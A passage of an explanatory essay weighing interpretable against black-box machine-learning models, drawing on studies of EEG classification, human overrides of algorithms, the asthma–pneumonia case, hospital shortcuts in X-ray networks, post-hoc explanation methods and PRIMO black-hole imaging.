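Doctors use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to look for seizures and similar patterns in critically ill patients. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a prototype network for this task on recordings from 2,711 patients. The network compares a new recording with stored examples, much as ProtoPNet does with birds. Some of its prototypes represent a state between two patterns, because doctors often see recordings that don't fit neatly into either category.

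Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. One group saw the model's prediction and a similar example the first time, and the other group saw them the second time. With this help, average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent, and all eight improved. They recognised 65 per cent of seizures with help and 45 per cent without.

This improvement is large, but the study does not show that readability caused it, because nobody in the study used a black box. An accurate prediction with no explanation might have helped just as much. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that these users also did better than people who had used a similar black box in an earlier study. That is much weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, since the two studies may have differed in their users and recordings. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which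 experts largely agreed, so the results may not apply to the ambiguous cases that doctors find hardest.

The network itself was at least as accurate as SPaRCNet, the best black box then available for the task. Its AUC was the same for one of the six patterns and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for the other five. However, the interpretable network's training started from SPaRCNet's weights, so it benefited from what SPaRCNet had learned. As with the image models, people can follow only its last steps. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician must still work out which features of two recordings made the network treat them as similar.

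The study shows that an interpretable model can help people without a loss of accuracy. It had no third group that saw only SPaRCNet's predictions, so it does not show whether the examples helped beyond the predictions themselves.

### Information the model lacks

Meehl and his colleagues had a standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

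A loan officer who has met two borrowers might be able to tell them apart even if they are identical in every column of the lender's data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* tests whether experts add anything by taking cases that look the same to an algorithm and checking whether the experts' judgements still help to predict how those cases will turn out. If they do, the experts must be using information that the algorithm does not have.

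People do not always make good use of information that an algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that splitting the difference between one's own prediction and an algorithm's increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, but a shopkeeper knows that a festival will raise sales to 140. If she splits the difference, she orders 120, which is too few because she has followed the algorithm too closely. For another product, the algorithm correctly predicts 100, and she guesses 60 without any special knowledge. If she splits the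 difference again, she orders 80, which is too few because she has not followed the algorithm closely enough.

In a second experiment, they told people which inputs the algorithm used, and error fell by 25 per cent. This is relevant to Rudin's worry that a judge cannot tell what has already gone into a COMPAS score. People overrule a model more sensibly when they know what it has left out. But a company can also publish a list of inputs for a black box, so this benefit does not require an interpretable model. In a third experiment, they encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and error fell by 34 per cent.

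*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. A shopkeeper might answer "40 more" for umbrellas and "no change" for another product. The paper proves that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error, because errors in her estimate of ordinary demand no longer affect the result.

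Field experiments show that such adjustments can raise profits. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarises one by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins or little sales history. One would expect a person's knowledge to matter when sales history is short, because the algorithm has little to learn from.

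The same introduction describes *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), a field experiment in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the task required and whether the algorithm disclosed its reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations. The gains were larger when people noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and used them to decide when to overrule it. Overrides could therefore help without disclosure, although people still needed some sign that a particular recommendation was wrong.

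Showing people results may help more than showing them a model's logic. In an experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, people used an AI to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Telling them afterwards how the AI's predictions had turned out increased their trust and improved their performance more than making the AI more interpretable did. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), also covered in the *Management Science* introduction, the share of managers who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34 to 50 per cent when they learned how well they had performed at hiring. A company can give people such feedback whether its model is interpretable or a black box.

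## Whether a well-tested model needs to be understood

A company can tell its staff how often a model has been right without knowing how the model works. Some philosophers think this record is enough to justify using the model. If careful tests show that an opaque model predicts better than the alternatives, they argue, people should use it whether or not they understand it. Their argument is about what to do when an opaque model is more accurate, not how often that happens.

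### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can use a well-tested model without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks the evidence that these drugs helped was reason enough to prescribe them.

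London also thinks that medical theories are often a worse guide than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Doctors' judgement is opaque too, since colleagues cannot inspect the associations behind it. He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is some assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

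This argument works only if the opaque model is more accurate than any readable one available and better predictions lead to better care. Above all, the model's accuracy in tests must carry over to the patients and decisions for which a hospital uses it.

London's own comparison with drugs shows why nobody should take that for granted. About half of the drugs that enter phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, fail there despite good earlier results. A high AUC on old records is more like those earlier results than a successful trial, because no doctor has yet treated a patient differently on the model's advice. London accepts this, and he wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on. He also wants prospective trials that compare the model with standard care and measure patient outcomes. Doctors would have about as good a reason to use a model that passed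 such a trial as they have to use lithium.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor doesn't have to follow the calculation but needs grounds for thinking the system reliable, such as checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model's assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

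These grounds support trust only in conditions like those they came from. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that the reliability of IBM's Watson for Oncology differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A model can also be thought more reliable than tests show. Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS as "highly accurate", but it was right only about 65 per cent of the time on the Florida records.

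Durán and Jongsma think that a trustworthy output still leaves open what to do. An algorithm might detect a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors could both believe the algorithm, yet one might give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Durán and Jongsma's main objection to demands for transparency is that explaining a black box with a second algorithm only moves the opacity to that algorithm. Suppose the second algorithm describes a skin-cancer classifier in terms of the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor must now trust that this description of the classifier is correct. This is a good objection to relying on post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a scorecard, which needs no second algorithm. Their only objection to models that are readable from the start is that building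 them might defeat the purpose of using AI. This assumes that such models would perform much worse.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known warning against relying on test accuracy alone comes from a project in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors recognised that this was because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

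Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a GAM that included pair terms, a forerunner of the EBM. The GAM also learned the asthma effect, but a doctor could see the effect in the model and correct it.

A test on held-out records from the same hospitals would give a better score to the model that makes this error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die under ordinary care, and that intensive care reduces this to 5 per cent. One model predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for each of these patients, and another predicts 20 per cent. In the held-out records 5 per cent died, so the first model has a Brier score of 0.048 for these patients and the second 0.070, where lower is better. The first model is better at predicting what happens under existing care. But if a hospital uses it to decide who can go home, it will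 send home asthmatic patients who need intensive care.

Records from other hospitals would not expose the problem either, if those hospitals also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A trial in which the model helped decide who went home could expose it without anyone reading the model, but perhaps only after some patients had been harmed.

London replies that the model correctly predicts risk given the usual treatment, and that a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than the usual treatment. It would be a mistake to use it to predict what would happen without that treatment. He points out that everyone's outcome depends partly on their care, and that even a simple model with full treatment records would learn that asthma is dangerous for patients who do not get intensive care.

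He is right, so correcting the asthma effect would not make the GAM safe for deciding who goes home. If doctors also treated older patients more aggressively, the age curve would be slightly too flat, and probably nobody reading it would object. Readable models learn such patterns as easily as opaque ones, and people catch only the patterns that surprise them. But someone still had to notice that the records could not show who could safely go home, and in this case people noticed because a model was readable.

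London also presents the case as a choice of transparency over accuracy. That description fits the 1990s project better than the later study, in which the GAM with pair terms had an AUC of 0.86 and a random forest had 0.85.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health, had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from those two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. The Indiana figure is rough, since only about 1 per cent of those images showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

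The researchers also found that networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 per cent of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital was nearly as useful as recognising the disease. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia.

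To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues changed the mix of training images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When pneumonia was equally common in the images from both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the two training sites. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one site as at the other, the score on held-out images rose, but the score in Indiana did not. As in the asthma case, relying on the wrong pattern improved the score on the ordinary test. This time an outside test revealed the problem, because telling Mount Sinai images from NIH images doesn't help detect pneumonia in Indiana.

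*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses a similar failure in cosmology. Researchers trained a neural network on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But a network trained on either of two families of simulations could not do this for galaxies from the other. Testing revealed the failure but not its cause, which Doboszewski and Elder say is hard to establish because the network is opaque. Understanding a model may therefore help more with repairing a fault than with detecting it.

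A milder version of the problem may partly explain why, in 2026, tabular foundation models have a smaller lead on BeyondArena, where some test cases come from later periods or different groups.

Readable models can also do worse outside the place where they were built. Wang and colleagues built re-arrest models in Florida and Kentucky, many of them readable, and the models tended to do worse in the other state. A hospital or court that adopts a model from elsewhere needs to test it on its own cases, whether or not people can read the model.

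### Less accurate models and better outcomes

Even if accuracy carries over, it may not help patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes lead to better health, because doctors have to interpret an output and decide what to do about it. They describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious regions of an image for them to examine themselves. One said the AI did not have to be very accurate for that purpose.

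Hatherley and colleagues also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. People do this more often when a system seems opaque. If doctors ignore an accurate black box, its accuracy is wasted. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice. They do not reject opaque systems, but they apply London's phrase to the opposite view, arguing that always putting accuracy first may itself be a lethal prejudice.

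Their general point is sound, since a better prediction that changes no decision is useless. But they don't name a medical system that was better for patients because it was easier to interpret, despite being less accurate. They note that there is little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefits patients, but they offer no better evidence for interpretable systems. Opacity also doesn't always make people less willing to follow an algorithm. In the Tapestry experiment, staff overruled the readable algorithm more often than the opaque one.

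The preferences Hatherley and colleagues appeal to could also change. Doctors might come to accept a black box after seeing it succeed in a trial. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

How much a readable model must help its users depends on the accuracy gap. Suppose a black box gives the correct output for 90 patients in 100 and a readable model for 87. If doctors always followed the black box, doctors using the readable model would have to correct three more errors than they introduced to match it. A gap of half a percentage point would be much easier to make up. Grote and Buchholz doubt that existing studies show that an expert with an interpretable model can outperform a stronger opaque one. Hatherley and colleagues give a good reason to run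 trials that measure patients' health, and either kind of model could do better in them.

### Explaining the black box afterwards

Hatherley and colleagues are sceptical of hospitals keeping an accurate black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. If a system rates a woman at high risk of breast cancer and highlights part of her scan, a doctor who disagrees has little reason to reconsider. The highlighting may show what influenced the system, but not whether that was a good basis for the judgement. An explanation written for programmers may also mean nothing to a doctor, and one simple enough for patients may be too crude for doctors or programmers.

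In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much explanations leave out. They reasoned that anyone who knows how a model uses its inputs should be able to predict its outputs. One of the methods they tested, partial dependence, calculates what the black box would predict on average if everyone in the data were 30 years old, then 31, and so on. This produces a curve for age, and every other input gets a curve in the same way. Selbæk and Hammer added up the curves to predict outputs for new cases. SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, so they turned those explanations into curves by averaging them over cases with similar input values.

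They used 13 real data sets, eight of them with yes-or-no outcomes, and four types of black box. The table gives some of the average AUCs for predicting the true outcome.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
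| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

None of the rebuilt predictors did better than the GAM, which needed no black box. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap of 0.017 to interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Explanations with one curve per input cannot show interactions. For example, borrowers might default if they have a new job or a new address but not both. A black box could predict every default, yet its partial dependence curves for job and address would both be flat at 50 per cent, as if neither mattered.

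Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent of one another, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary of a model with one curve per input. This summary omits the interactions between inputs that make the black box more accurate than an additive model. A hospital that keeps the black box still benefits from those interactions, but its doctors cannot see them in the curves.

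The size of the gap depends on choices in the study. The GAM had no pair terms, and adding them might have narrowed the gap. But 0.917 is an average over four types of black box, so the best one on each data set probably did better. The test also measures how much information an explanation contains, not how much of it a person would understand.

The SHAP curves accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the black box's own predictions, and the LIME curves for 54 per cent. Users may have trouble telling when an explanation is poor. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations and found that the damaged versions scored better on two established measures of quality, which favour simple or sparse explanations.

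Post-hoc methods can still find faults. A partial dependence plot for asthma would probably have revealed the pattern in the pneumonia network. In the X-ray study, heatmaps of a network trained to recognise the hospital system highlighted metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Finding a fault this way is useful even if the explanation is incomplete. But when a method finds no fault, that is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because there may be a fault in what the explanation leaves out.

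### Images of black holes

Tests can replace understanding only if there is a way to find out the right answer, as there often is in astronomy. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project in which volunteers marked asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble telescope, and a neural network trained on their work then searched the whole archive. It proposed 2,487 new trails, and scientists who examined them confirmed 1,701. The scientists did not need to understand the network to discard the rest. Grote and Buchholz make a similar point about AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, so accuracy matters more there than interpretability.

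An image of a black hole is harder to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into the equivalent of an Earth-sized dish with most of its surface missing. Very different images fit the data equally well, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions. For the first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, released in 2019, the collaboration used several methods with general assumptions, such as smoothness, and trusted the features on which the methods agreed, including the bright ring.

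*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) applied a machine learning method, PRIMO, to the same observations. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated images how coarse and fine details tend to go together, and used this to fill the gaps in the observations. The resulting image was about twice as sharp. *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues, 2022) had already tested the method on artificial observations and shown that it could reconstruct simulated black holes that differed significantly from those in its training set. PRIMO therefore does more than reproduce its training images. But these tests used simulations too, and according to *Coloring Black Holes* (2026), nobody can check the simulations against real data at the necessary resolution. Some of the telescope's researchers lacked confidence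 in the PRIMO image, though none published a direct objection, and the collaboration as a whole did not sign the 2023 paper.

Doboszewski and Elder describe when scientists can trust an opaque method without interpreting it. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and scientists should keep track of biases their choices may introduce. They should also have tested the method in conditions already explored with other methods. Beyond those conditions, they should trust it only where independent methods agree with it.

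The PRIMO paper also includes a version of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, which other methods can check. They cannot check the finer details, because no other method has produced an image that sharp. Even agreement with the 2019 image would be weaker support than it seems, because PRIMO's simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same data. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists should not rely on the finer details. They would worry even more about using PRIMO on the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because no existing simulation of it matches all eleven properties that astronomers have checked.

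PRIMO builds an image by adding up weighted components, a procedure that people can follow much more easily than a neural network's. Knowing how it works helped its critics identify the details that came from the simulations as the ones to doubt, but it did not let them check whether those details were real. Observations at higher resolution could do that, and they would be just as good a test if PRIMO were a black box.
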